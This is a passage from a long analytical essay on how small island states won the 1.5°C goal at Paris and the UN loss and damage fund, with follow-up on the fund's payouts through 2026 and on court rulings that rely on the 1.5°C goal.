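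Saudi Arabia still objected, and negotiators for several large emitters said they were shocked that the issue had come up. The 114 countries could not outvote them, but they could withhold consensus, and some sounded ready to. Denis Lowe, the environment minister of Barbados, said leaving 1.5°C out would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist.

### How the High Ambition Coalition formed

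The HAC started as a series of private meetings between ministers. De Brum was its best-known organiser. King (2015), reporting from Paris for the news site Climate Home, wrote that de Brum, then 70, had spent 2015 travelling between Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas to find allies. People began making exaggerated claims about who founded the coalition as soon as the conference ended.

Europe's claim came from its climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, who called the coalition a "masterplan of Europe and its allies" in a speech two days after the agreement (*EU Climate Commissioner*). He traced it to a meeting that he and Norway's minister chaired in Berlin on 17 May 2015. Twelve other countries sent ministers or officials: three AOSIS members (Grenada, the Marshall Islands and St Lucia), two LDCs (Angola and Gambia), Germany, Britain, Switzerland and four Latin American countries.

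Dean Bialek, a negotiator for the Marshall Islands, told King that de Brum first sounded out other governments in July, at a ministerial meeting in Paris. Alden Meyer, an American campaigner who followed the talks, also dated the group to July. The two stories are compatible, since the Marshall Islands was on Arias Cañete's list for Berlin, and he and de Brum both spent the year recruiting. King could not establish whose idea the group was.

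The accounts differ more over what the coalition was for. Arias Cañete, the European commissioner, said the ministers in Berlin wanted a long-term goal, reviews every five years, common rules on transparency and fair climate finance. He did not mention 1.5°C in that list or anywhere else in the speech, so the speech provides no evidence that 1.5°C was part of any European masterplan. Bialek described 1.5°C as a key part of the goal for the Marshall Islands, and said the coalition was "instrumental in opening some developed countries up to the idea".

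The ministers met again in Luxembourg, Paris and New York, usually alongside larger events. By November those attending represented more than 80 countries. The United States approached them the day before a ministerial meeting that month. This surprised Arias Cañete, who had seen little flexibility from the Americans all year.

On Sunday 6 December, halfway through the conference, ministers and senior envoys had dinner at Drouant, a Michelin-starred restaurant in central Paris. The guests came from the EU, the United States, Norway, Mexico, Colombia, Angola and four island states, including Tuvalu. They agreed that the talks were drifting towards a weak deal. Giza Gaspar-Martins, the Angolan who chaired the LDC Group, had attended earlier gatherings over coffee, breakfast and lunch, and told Burley that good food had played an important part.

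The coalition went public over the next three days. On Tuesday the EU announced a common position with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. On Wednesday 9 December, John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said the United States would join. De Brum then held a press conference with Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, and ministers from Europe, Africa and Latin America. They asked for regular reviews, a path to a low-carbon economy, $100 billion a year for developing countries and "firm recognition" of a goal below 1.5°C. Hours earlier, the EU had still been pressing Stern to accept tougher legal language as a condition of joining.

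Canada, Japan and Australia followed, along with several more islands. New members had to visit de Brum's delegation in person and shake hands. Brazil's joining mattered most because Brazil negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa, which were resisting stricter reviews and transparency rules. King places Brazil's decision a day after the American one, while Arias Cañete gives no date but puts it after Canada's and Japan's. Bialek said Brazil's break with its usual allies gave the French hosts room to keep pushing for a strong deal. The French received constant informal briefings on how well the coalition was holding together.

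Near the end of the talks, the coalition's members walked into the plenary together, wearing strips of coconut husk that two women in the Marshallese delegation had made. Witnesses disagree on the day. Arias Cañete places the walk after a meeting on Friday 11 December, while King describes it as the entrance to the final plenary on Saturday. The former negotiators in Marshall Islands Journal's *Climate 'state of play'* agree with King, and remember de Brum leading ministers in arm in arm.

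#### What the coalition was not

"To be clear this is not a negotiating group," de Brum said at the High Ambition Coalition's launch. Its members also disagreed about 1.5°C. The islands wanted it as the limit, while the Americans seemed happy to keep 2°C as the core goal and "would accept a mention" of 1.5°C, according to Clark (2015), in *US joins 'ambition coalition' at UN climate talks*.

It was also unclear which countries belonged to the coalition. Reporters wrote of more than 100 members, probably because the EU's 28 countries, the 79 in its joint announcement and the United States add up to 108. That total includes Tuvalu, whose envoy, Ian Fry, had been at the dinner on 6 December. By the last evening of the conference, he was calling the coalition "a self proclaimed group" that his country did not belong to.

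Liu Zhenmin, the deputy head of China's delegation, dismissed the coalition as "a kind of performance by some members". *How the world got a climate deal*, a Reuters article published by the World Economic Forum, paraphrased this as a stunt. Liu had a point about the walk and the coconut husks, but a performance can still change what governments are willing to do in public. Arias Cañete said that the argument was no longer between rich and poor countries but between the willing and the unwilling, and that nobody wanted to look unwilling. China and India could no longer speak for a united developing world once Brazil and most of the poorest countries had joined the United States in the coalition.

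### What "pursuing efforts" requires

Article 2.1(a) of the Paris Agreement sets two limits on warming above pre-industrial levels and uses different verbs for each. Governments aim at "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". The stated reason for the lower limit is that it "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change".

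Holding warming below a level means achieving a result, but pursuing efforts only means trying, so a state that tries hard and fails has not obviously broken its word. The clause also doesn't add to any state's own duties. Those come from other articles, which require each party to take measures at home towards its climate plan and to make each new plan go further than the last. Critics can judge those plans against the 1.5°C goal, but the goal doesn't specify what any government must put in them.

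Lawyers and scientists can also read the goal in two ways, as Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) explains. The strict reading is that warming should never pass 1.5°C, while the looser one lets it do so temporarily, as long as it always stays well below 2°C and comes back down.

In the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, law professor Maxine Burkett called the 1.5°C goal "almost entirely illusory" because the agreement did not require countries to stop burning fossil fuels. The agreement's aim is only to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Climate Analytics sees more value in that deadline, and doubts that governments would have accepted any deadline without a temperature goal to base it on. By its figures, however, emissions must reach zero between 2060 and 2080 for 1.5°C and between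 2080 and 2100 for 2°C. Both periods fall in the second half of the century, so the world could meet the deadline and still be heading for 2°C.

Signing therefore required little of large emitters. They had submitted their national plans before the conference and did not have to rewrite them. Those plans pointed to warming of about 3°C, as the Maldivian minister who chaired AOSIS complained in BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*. Arias Cañete said after Paris that the EU would not consider changing its climate goals until 2020. The islands did obtain one practical follow-up, an invitation for the UN science panel to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emission cuts needed to stay within that limit.

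### Science, numbers or sponsors

In *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, Benjamin and Thomas (2016) give most of the credit to the expert dialogue. They wrote six weeks after Paris and traced the "convoluted" course of the review's findings through the conference. The dates partly support them. The experts reported in the year of the agreement, and after that no government could easily maintain that 2°C was safe. But the report alone did not persuade the large emitters. Months later, the EU was still insisting on 2°C, and the secretariat was still promoting it.

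Moral authority has a similar weakness as an explanation, because the islands made much the same appeal in 2009, with the same slogan, and got a different result. It probably does help to explain why so many countries with no atolls of their own took up the cause. Federica Genovese, a political scientist, later examined country position papers, conference texts and public statements to see what a weak state gains from being considered vulnerable. She argues that moral authority depends on strong states, whose leaders make concessions when domestic debates about justice put pressure on them. The US government was more receptive to the islands' appeal in 2015 than it had been in 2009.

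#### Borrowed power

Studies of AOSIS's earlier successes put more weight on how it negotiated. Carola Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) found that from 1990 to 1997 the alliance shaped the talks far more than its members' own power would predict, because it drew on power from outside. It appealed to interests that other countries shared, raised moral concerns and kept to the rules. It also prepared early, while other groups were still working out their positions.

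Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, checked whether the alliance was holding together. They coded its written submissions from 1995 onwards, looked at who sat on its delegations, and counted interventions in the sessions before Copenhagen. From 2006, most members made at least one submission of their own and the group's share of the total fell, but Betzold and colleagues still judged AOSIS cohesive. Both studies end before Paris, so they explain how the islands could run such a campaign but not why it succeeded when it did.

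In Paris, the Least Developed Countries (LDC) Group borrowed its lawyers and administrative help from IIED, a London research institute. Donors including the Irish government funded this support. The group worked from a small office with one printer. Russia, China, Brazil and Canada had each registered more than 300 delegates, while Tanzania had registered 20. When the new draft appeared on 9 December, some LDC negotiators left the plenary without a copy and had to look for it online, according to Burley, who was shadowing their chair.

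Asking for more than they expected to get may also have helped the island states. For LSE's *The latest UN climate change conference in Warsaw highlighted the role* (2013), Genovese collected national positions on more than 30 issues at the talks between 2001 and 2011. Poor countries with moderate preferences did best by siding with the majority. Vulnerable countries that cared intensely about an issue did better by taking extreme positions, which pulled the outcome towards them. Paris fits this pattern quite well. AOSIS asked for "well below 1.5°C", and the Paris Agreement changed the old limit of "below 2°C" to "well below 2°C" and added the 1.5°C goal.

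#### The hosts' fear of another Copenhagen

Ourbak and Magnan attribute the outcome to the review, the allies AOSIS won in Africa and Asia, its communications, and its work with the Climate Vulnerable Forum and the HAC. Their article is a commentary and does not test these causes against each other, but Ourbak was unusually well placed to observe the talks because he handled relations with low-lying countries for the French presidency.

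Copenhagen had collapsed partly because delegations objected to a deal they had not seen, and the French presidency did not want a repeat. Climate Analytics says the French also knew they needed "a meaningful way to accommodate" 1.5°C if they wanted an agreement. They put Claudia Salerno in charge of drafting the preamble. She was the Venezuelan delegate who had cut her hand in 2009 while banging her country's nameplate to get the floor. Pa Ousman Jarju, a Gambian minister and former chair of the LDC Group, ran a working group with a British colleague. In *The Battle for Small Island Developing States*, St Lucia's James Fletcher (2021) recounts chairing the talks on ambition, where he had to stay neutral on a question that concerned the survival of the islands he was also leading.

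#### The American part

The best case for American sponsorship is in Reuters's account for the World Economic Forum. Stern's team faced demands to put financial promises into binding language, and joined the coalition to break up the alliance of developing countries behind those demands. This "brought the 1.5 goal back into play", with pledges of hundreds of millions of dollars to help poor and island countries cope with climate change. Kerry offered $800 million in adaptation grants. The Americans' conditions included a clause that kept the agreement's article on loss and damage from creating any liability.

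Reuters exaggerates, because the goal had already been in the October draft for seven weeks and 114 governments were backing it. The High Ambition Coalition also exaggerates when it claims authorship of the goal, since AOSIS had demanded it seven years before the coalition existed.

Yet the American position of 9 December, as Clark reported it, was very close to what the conference adopted three days later. The core limit stayed at 2°C, and 1.5°C was also mentioned. Gaspar-Martins had asked for the strongest option in the draft on the evening of 9 December but did not get it. The large emitters seem to have had the final say over how binding the 1.5°C goal would be for them.

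Farhana Yamin's account in *The High Ambition Coalition* (2021) allows for both. She worked with AOSIS at Copenhagen, which she remembers as a diplomatic disaster, and advised the Marshall Islands in Paris. In her view, ambitious countries failed in 2009 because they were "stuck in silos within their own coalitions". Informal meetings over the following years, such as those of the Cartagena Dialogue between rich and poor countries, built the relationships that the HAC later used. She credits the coalition with an outcome beyond the lowest common denominator, but she thinks it suited the circumstances of its time and declined after Paris, when the EU and others failed to deliver and Americans elected Donald Trump. Yamin, Bialek and Arias Cañete all had a stake in the coalition's reputation, so their agreement that it was decisive is weaker evidence than it seems.

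The dates suggest that procedure and coalition size kept the 1.5°C goal in the negotiations until the last week of the talks. The islands obtained a review in 2010, kept their wording in the draft from 2011, and had the support of most governments before the United States joined the coalition. The dates do not show that this would have been enough to get the goal into the final agreement. The French hosts' need for consensus and the American decision to join also affected the outcome, and because both came into play in the same few days, we cannot tell what would have happened without one of them.

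Supporters of a universal forum can still point to the contrast with Copenhagen, where a few large emitters settled the text among themselves, chose 2°C and left 1.5°C for a later assessment. 1.5°C became part of the goal only when every delegation had to accept the result. Supporters of clubs can answer that the large emitters accepted it in a form that required very little of them.

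## What won the loss and damage fund, and what it has paid

Small island states asked for money before they asked for a temperature limit. In December 1991, while governments were still drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of AOSIS that rich countries insure the islands against rising seas. Governments agreed 31 years later to create a UN fund for *loss and damage*, meaning the climate harm that neither emission cuts nor adaptation prevents. That fund lacks most of the features that would have made the 1991 scheme pay out.

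### From an insurance pool to a dialogue

Under the 1991 plan, industrialised countries would have paid into an international pool, which would have compensated small island and low-lying coastal developing countries for damage from sea level rise. A formula set each contributor's share of the bill:

S = ½ × (G ÷ total G) + ½ × (E ÷ total E)

where G is the country's gross national product, E is its carbon dioxide emissions, and the totals cover all the contributing countries. A country with 30% of the group's income and 40% of its emissions would have paid 35%. Half of the charge therefore reflected what a country could afford, and half reflected what it had emitted. AOSIS adapted the idea from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, under which governments split the cost of compensation according to national income and reactor capacity.

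The plan would have paid out when the sea reached agreed levels, so no island would have had to prove whose emissions had caused the flooding. Contributors could not have chosen how much to pay. But the plan covered only one kind of harm and one group of victims.

Governments left the pool out of the convention, which mentions insurance only as one of the things parties should consider. The convention does require rich countries to help pay for adaptation in developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, and that phrase became important again in 2022. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), developed countries then resisted significant progress on loss and damage finance for a long time.

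The phrase "loss and damage" first appeared in a COP decision in Bali in 2007. A year later, AOSIS proposed a mechanism that would combine insurance, risk management and compensation for slow damage such as lost land. The next major step came at the Warsaw conference in November 2013, which opened three days after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines, where it killed more than 6,000 people. Fiji was chairing the G77, whose negotiators walked out of the loss and damage talks in the small hours because they thought rich countries were refusing to engage.

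The conference then created the Warsaw International Mechanism, under a committee with ten members from developed countries and ten from developing ones. The mechanism was meant to gather knowledge, coordinate the bodies working on the problem and strengthen "action and support", including finance, but it had no money to give out.

In Paris two years later, the islands wanted loss and damage to have its own article in the treaty, separate from adaptation. They got Article 8, which recognises the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" such harm and says that parties "should" cooperate on it. In return, the United States obtained paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, which states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

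Paragraph 51 limits what anyone can claim under Article 8, but it does not refer to the general rules of international law on states that harm one another. When the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Tuvalu and several other Pacific states joined the agreement, they declared that they were not giving up any rights under those rules, and the International Court of Justice considered the rules in its 2025 opinion. Within the climate talks, though, paragraph 51 meant that any money for loss and damage would be aid, and donors could choose how much to give.

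At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, AOSIS and the rest of the G77 asked for a new finance facility for loss and damage. The United States and the EU refused, and the conference agreed instead to the "Glasgow Dialogue", a series of discussions running until 2024. Scotland, which was hosting the talks but is not a party to the convention, promised £2 million. The sum was tiny but awkward for larger governments that had said such payments were impossible.

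### Sharm el-Sheikh, November 2022

The first of the Glasgow discussions, at Bonn in June 2022, produced no decision. Pakistan, which chaired the G77 that year, then asked for loss and damage funding to have its own agenda item for the first time, at COP27 in Egypt. Governments first fought over whether to accept that item, which would determine whether they negotiated about a fund at all.

That fight lasted through the two days before the conference and delayed its opening. Under the compromise, the agenda would include "funding arrangements" for loss and damage, and governments would aim for a decision by 2024. Sameh Shoukry, the Egyptian president of the conference, read out an understanding that the item did not involve liability or compensation. Rich countries had thus extended paragraph 51 to the new talks before they began. They had also avoided the word "fund", and "arrangements"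 could instead mean insurance schemes, disaster aid or existing climate funds.

Pakistan had a strong case of its own. Floods that summer had killed more than 1,700 people there and affected 33 million, and the government and the World Bank put the damage and economic losses at about $30 billion. Pakistan's climate minister, Sherry Rehman, and its chief negotiator, Nabeel Munir, spoke both for the G77 and for a country that had just suffered one of the year's worst disasters.

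AOSIS, then chaired by Antigua and Barbuda, had circulated its own design for a "response fund" before the conference. Antigua and Barbuda's environment minister, Molwyn Joseph, said that leaving Egypt without a fund would betray the people who had worked for one. The alliance threatened to walk out. Delegations that walk out give up the chance to object, but they put pressure on the host and the governments that stay by embarrassing them. Egypt badly wanted a success at what it had billed as an African COP.

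The EU at first preferred what its negotiators called a "mosaic of solutions" to a fund. In the second week, Germany launched one of these solutions, an insurance and disaster protection scheme called the Global Shield. On the night of Thursday 17 November, the EU's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered a fund on three conditions: it would serve only the most vulnerable countries, more governments would pay into it (widely taken to mean China), and the conference would agree on faster emission cuts.

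Tuvalu's finance minister, Seve Paeniu, quickly welcomed the offer as a breakthrough. This was natural, since Tuvalu would have qualified under any definition of vulnerability and also wanted the emission cuts. Pakistan might not have qualified, because it is neither a small island state nor a least developed country. The G77 kept asking for a fund open to developing countries in general.

The United States was now the main opponent. John Kerry, its climate envoy, had said a week earlier that his country would not set up a legal structure tied to compensation or liability. On Saturday 19 November, the Americans dropped their opposition to a fund. They could do so without contradicting Kerry because the text created no liability and obliged nobody to contribute. The conference adopted the text before dawn on Sunday.

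According to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, the decision set up a fund to assist "developing countries that are particularly vulnerable" to climate change. The wording came from the 1992 climate convention, and the parties again left it undefined. This allowed the EU to say it had limited the fund to vulnerable countries, while Pakistan could still claim to be one of them.

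### Why the bloc held

The G77 could easily have split over who should pay. In the first week, Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said on behalf of AOSIS that China and India were major polluters and should pay too. This was close to the EU's position and far from China's. Xie Zhenhua, China's climate envoy, supported a fund but said developed countries were the ones obliged to finance it.

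The bloc stayed together partly because members such as China and Saudi Arabia could support a broad fund without promising any money. The fund also appealed to the oil exporters because it diverted pressure from fossil fuels. The EU had tried to offer money for vulnerable countries in exchange for stronger action on emissions. The islands got their fund, but the final text left out most of the emission cuts the EU wanted. Timmermans threatened to walk out over this on the last Saturday, but stayed.

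A narrower fund might have served the islands better in one way, since fewer countries would have shared it. Pakistan's floods alone cost about 36 times as much as everything donors had pledged to the fund by April 2026. But the islands had reasons to distrust the offer. Nobody had defined "most vulnerable", and an income test could have excluded the Bahamas or Barbados, which are too rich for most aid but can lose a large part of a year's output to one hurricane. The islands would also have had to negotiate the fund's rules, and later its budget, while the larger developing countries stood aside or opposed them.

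AOSIS therefore chose a larger coalition over a fund reserved for small islands, reversing its 1991 plan. The drawback became clearer once there was money to divide.

### A fund at the World Bank

A committee of 24 countries, 14 of them developing, spent 2023 designing the fund. The hardest question was who should host it. The United States and other donors wanted the World Bank to do so, arguing that a new institution would take years to build. Developing countries objected that the bank mostly makes loans, charges high fees and has always had an American president. Three AOSIS members (Cuba, the Cook Islands and Niue) do not belong to the bank.

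A meeting in Aswan in October failed over this. Two weeks later, in Abu Dhabi, the developing countries accepted the bank as host for an interim period of four years, on the condition that the fund would have its own board and choose its own director, and that countries that were not members of the bank could still apply for money. The parties approved the arrangement on the first day of COP28 in Dubai, and governments began announcing pledges within minutes.

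The fund's board has 26 members, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Small island developing states have two reserved seats, and the least developed countries have two. An island can also hold one of the regional seats. The Dominican Republic, an AOSIS member, became co-chair in 2026 alongside Norway. The board seeks consensus but, unlike the COP, can vote when consensus fails. A decision then needs four-fifths of the members present and voting. If all 26 vote, six can block a decision, so the developed countries can do so on their own, while the four members in seats reserved for small islands and least developed countries need allies.

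The World Bank arrangement has continued to cause problems. In April 2026 the board approved grants of up to $250,000 to help countries prepare their applications, as Hong (2026) reported in *Loss and Damage Fund Board operationalizes country support system*. The scheme was worth $7.5 million a year, enough to give 30 countries the maximum grant. Members argued at length over who should approve the grants. Japan wanted the board involved because it considered the sums "significant". Richard Sherman of South Africa replied that many of the same governments let the head of the Green Climate Fund, the UN's largest climate fund, approve far larger amounts, and he asked them to stop trying to micromanage the staff.

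By July the scheme had stalled because of friction over the World Bank's role as trustee, according to *Loss and damage fund board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role* (Hong, 2026). Hong, like Chatterjee and Kung, writes for the Third World Network, but the quotations from both sides show that they disagree.

#### The reserved half

At a meeting in Barbados in April 2025, the board agreed on a $250 million start-up phase for 2025 and 2026. Members from rich countries had pushed the figure down from around $300 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. The money comes in grants of $5 million to $20 million. Governments can receive it directly into their budgets, which the UNFCCC describes as a first for a multilateral climate fund.

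At least half of this money must go to small island developing states and least developed countries. e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase* reports that developed countries pushed hard for this guarantee, while most developing countries wanted only a target. The sides were much the same as at Sharm el-Sheikh, with rich countries favouring the most vulnerable and the larger developing countries resisting a limit on their own share. This time the most vulnerable countries got a guarantee without leaving the bloc.

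The floor guarantees islands and least developed countries $125 million. A fund for them alone would have given them all $250 million, if donors had put in the same amount, so the choice they made in 2022 could cost them roughly $125 million. The cost may be smaller, because the floor is only a minimum. By early April 2026, countries had requested $165.9 million, of which $116.4 million, or 70%, was for islands and least developed countries, according to Hong's figures.

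### Pledges, requests and a first grant

The United States left the board in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and named no replacement. It had pledged $17.5 million, about 2% of all pledges to the fund by April 2026, and the fund's rules did not require it to pay more or to stay on the board. Under the 1991 formula, its share would have been well over a third, because it has the largest economy and the highest emissions of any rich country.

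Other donors have been slow to pay what they pledged. By April 2025 they had pledged $768.4 million and paid $321 million, according to *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund* by CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries. A year later, the World Bank reported $822.06 million in pledges and contributions, of which $422.09 million had arrived in cash. New pledges over the year thus came to about $54 million. The outlook is worse, since public pledges of all kinds of climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to a Carbon Brief analysis in Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

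CVF-V20 also cites an estimate that developing countries would need $395 billion in 2025 alone to deal with loss and damage. The table compares the fund's money with that figure.

| Money in the fund | Amount | Share of one year's estimated need | Need for each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pledges and contributions, April 2026 | $822 million | 0.21% | $480 |
| Cash received, April 2026 | $422 million | 0.11% | $936 |
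| Start-up grants, average per year | $125 million | 0.03% | $3,160 |

The first two rows make the fund look more adequate than it is, because they compare several years of fundraising with a single year of need. Everything donors had pledged since 2023 would have covered about 18 hours of estimated need in 2025. Estimates of need are uncertain and depend heavily on what they count, but even if the true figure were a third as high, the pledges would cover well under 1% of that year's need.

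The applications are a more concrete measure of demand. The call for requests closed on 15 June 2026, and by the July board meeting the total requested had risen from $165.9 million to $2.8 billion. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that the fund had $474 million available. The start-up phase would cover only about one-eleventh of the amount requested, and at $20 million per grant, its money would run out after a dozen grants.

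#### Nepal

*Cash only* (Couronne, 2025) reported that the fund expected to start paying in mid-2026. The board was due to consider its first grants, for Caribbean and African countries, in July, according to *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead* (Eco-Business). The board had still not approved any of the requests by COP31 in November.

Nepal was the first country for which the fund set money aside, although it had not applied through the normal call. A flood hit the Trisuli valley on 26 August, and Nepali ministers wrote to the fund within five days. Two months after the flood, at least 5,000 people were still missing. On 22 October the board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026), an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, called the request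 a key test of the fund's credibility.

The fund acted within two months, which is fast for a body of this kind. But $1.6 million of the grant is for administrative costs, and Nepal must submit a detailed plan before it can spend the rest. Awale writes in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that rebuilding will cost about $4.7 billion, of which the grant covers 0.4%. Some board members reportedly worried about setting a precedent. In *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), the Fill the Fund campaign welcomed the decision but called the sum "a fraction of the need" and asked for a permanent way to respond quickly to disasters.

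The case also raised the problem AOSIS had tried to avoid in 1991, which was having to prove that climate change caused a particular disaster. Awale reports that some people blamed the flood on geology and on building in a dangerous valley. Manjeet Dhakal, an adviser to the chair of the LDC Group, answered that studies strongly linked the flood to global warming. Such disputes will keep arising if a fund responds to single disasters, whereas a trigger based on sea level would have settled them in advance.

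#### The fund at COP31

Developing countries used Nepal's flood as their main example at Antalya a few weeks later. The Arab Group and the Philippines wanted the conference to tell the board to develop a procedure for rapid payments. China asked for a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting. The EU said this would micromanage the board. New Zealand thought any new guidance was "premature" before the board had approved its first requests. The final decision only encourages the board to learn from its experience so far (Hong 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*).

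The LDC Group also wanted the text to call on developed countries for substantial new grants. A weaker draft recognised the importance of "adequate and predictable resources". The final text included neither. No payment to Nepal or any other country had been reported by early December 2026, four years after the conference that created the fund.

The loss and damage fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders at Antalya that the fund had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026). He promised less bureaucracy but said grants alone could not be enough for a problem of this scale.

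### Who won it, and how much they won

Small island states have the best claim to the idea of a loss and damage fund. They proposed it before the UN climate convention existed and revived it in 2008, when few other governments were interested. By 2022 they had been asking for three decades, so persistence does not explain why they succeeded that year.

The G77's size is the usual alternative explanation for the fund, but it does not easily explain why the same bloc made much the same demand at Glasgow a year earlier and got only a dialogue. The bloc's membership had not changed by Sharm el-Sheikh, but the demand now had its own place on the agenda, so a conference that did nothing would have visibly failed on one of its main subjects. Pakistan, which chaired the G77, had also just suffered severe floods, and Egypt, the host, needed a result. The EU then changed its position, which left the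 United States isolated in its opposition.

In the last three days, AOSIS had real leverage inside the G77, because the larger countries needed the islands' moral claim as much as the islands needed the bloc's numbers. The EU's offer was aimed at the islands and the poorest countries, and it would have worked if they had accepted it. Pakistan and China would then have been asking for money mainly for themselves, with much less sympathy. Neither the islands nor the larger countries would probably have won the fund without the other.

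Whether the fund counts as a win depends on what the islands were trying to get. If they wanted the damage paid for, they have so far fallen short by a factor of several hundred. New institutions are often slow, and the loss and damage fund has been no slower than the Green Climate Fund, which governments agreed to set up in 2010 and which approved its first projects in 2015. But by then the Green Climate Fund had pledges of about $10 billion, more than ten times what has been pledged to the loss and damage fund.

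The islands did better at getting rich countries to accept that they should help at all. In 2021 the United States and the EU would not agree to a fund. Five years later, the argument was about its size and speed, and the countries most at risk had seats on its board and a claim to half of its first grants. These are procedural gains, which a conference that works by consensus was able to grant. In exchange, the islands and their allies gave up liability and the compulsory contributions of the 1991 formula, so the amount of money still depends on what each donor chooses to give. Supporters of clubs would expect that result from any rule that the paying countries must accept. It is also a warning for governments that want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, as Mottley does, because the islands found it much easier to get a fund created than to get money paid into it.

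## How far the islands' gains have bound large emitters

The loss and damage fund depends on what donors choose to give, and the 1.5°C goal leaves each government to choose its own emission cuts. Supporters of clubs therefore treat the goal as an aspiration, but scientists, lawmakers and judges have since used it in ways that the large emitters did not agree to in Paris in 2015. How much this has constrained those emitters is less clear, and by November 2026 the island states were divided over how hard to press them.

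### From a temperature to a date

In October 2018 the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, published the special report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested in Paris. Its scientists expected 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C, a large difference for a country built on coral. They calculated that to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. For 2°C, the cut by 2030 would be about 25%, and emissions could reach zero around 2070.

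The Paris Agreement's deadline, in the second half of the century, was compatible with either temperature limit. After 2018, the 1.5°C limit had a specific date that parliaments could put into law. A week after the IPCC published its report, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, then an 80% cut by 2050. Parliament raised it to 100% in June 2019. The EU wrote climate neutrality by 2050 into law in 2021, and Japan and South Korea announced the same date in October 2020.

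Other large emitters chose later dates. China promised carbon neutrality before 2060, Saudi Arabia chose 2060 and India chose 2070. The IPCC's date is for the world as a whole, so poorer countries can reasonably take longer, but only if richer ones reach net zero well before 2050. Few richer countries plan to do so.

The parties also strengthened the goal in later COP decisions. At Glasgow in 2021 they resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit, with less emphasis on 2°C than before. At Dubai in 2023 they recognised that meeting that limit would require cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. They also called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels.

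Governments can still abandon their climate commitments. Joe Biden set a net-zero target for 2050, and Donald Trump dropped it. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and Trump announced that month that it would also leave the climate convention. Leaving the agreement required a year's notice and carried no penalty.

### The goal in national courts

Even a government that keeps its climate target may have to defend it in court. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of its climate law because legislators had set no path for emissions after 2030, which would leave younger people with most of the burden. The judges relied on the Paris temperature goal, which the German law had adopted. Within weeks the government moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

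The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older women, partly because the country had never worked out a national carbon budget. Two months later, the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland had already done enough.

A Dutch court went further in 2021, ordering Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, a figure the judges took from research on 1.5°C. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage that a single company should cut. Any court that tries to enforce the 1.5°C goal faces this problem, because governments agreed on a limit for the whole planet and never divided it up. The German judges avoided the problem by demanding a plan and leaving the size of the cuts to parliament.

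These rulings bound governments that already had climate laws and obeyed their courts. The EU now produces about 6% of the world's emissions. In China, India and the United States, judges have done far less to hold national policy to the 1.5°C limit.

### Warming so far, and what it can prove

The World Meteorological Organization estimated that the global temperature was about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels in 2024 and about 1.44°C above them in 2025. Scientists measure the 1.5°C goal as an average over about two decades, so one year above that level does not breach it. But the long-term average is now close to the limit, and the UN expects the world to pass it.

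The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans with the goal each year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies and 2.3–2.5°C if every country fully carried out its pledges. The previous year's figures were 3.1°C and 2.6–2.8°C. UNEP attributed about 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in its own methods and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. After COP31, Gulf News' *COP31 climate talks end without major deal* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press and AFP, gave a range of 2.7–3°C without separating policies from pledges.

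At the time of the Paris conference, UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming. It is unclear how much of the drop in projections since then is due to the islands, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over the same decade, partly because China wanted to dominate those industries. That would probably have happened under a 2°C goal too. But missing 1.5°C would not show that the goal had no effect, since the world might have missed it by more without the goal.

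Decisions are better evidence when their makers cited 1.5°C as a reason. The British law is the clearest example, because the request to the advisers came so soon after the IPCC report. The goal seems to have changed what some governments did, mostly those already inclined to act. There is much less evidence that it influenced the emitters whose cuts the islands need most.

### What the International Court of Justice held

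Vanuatu turned to the International Court of Justice to reach those emitters. Palau had tried and failed in 2011 to get the UN General Assembly to put climate change before the court. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific revived the idea and persuaded Vanuatu's government to adopt it. Vanuatu assembled a core group of 18 countries from several continents, which drafted the questions for the court.

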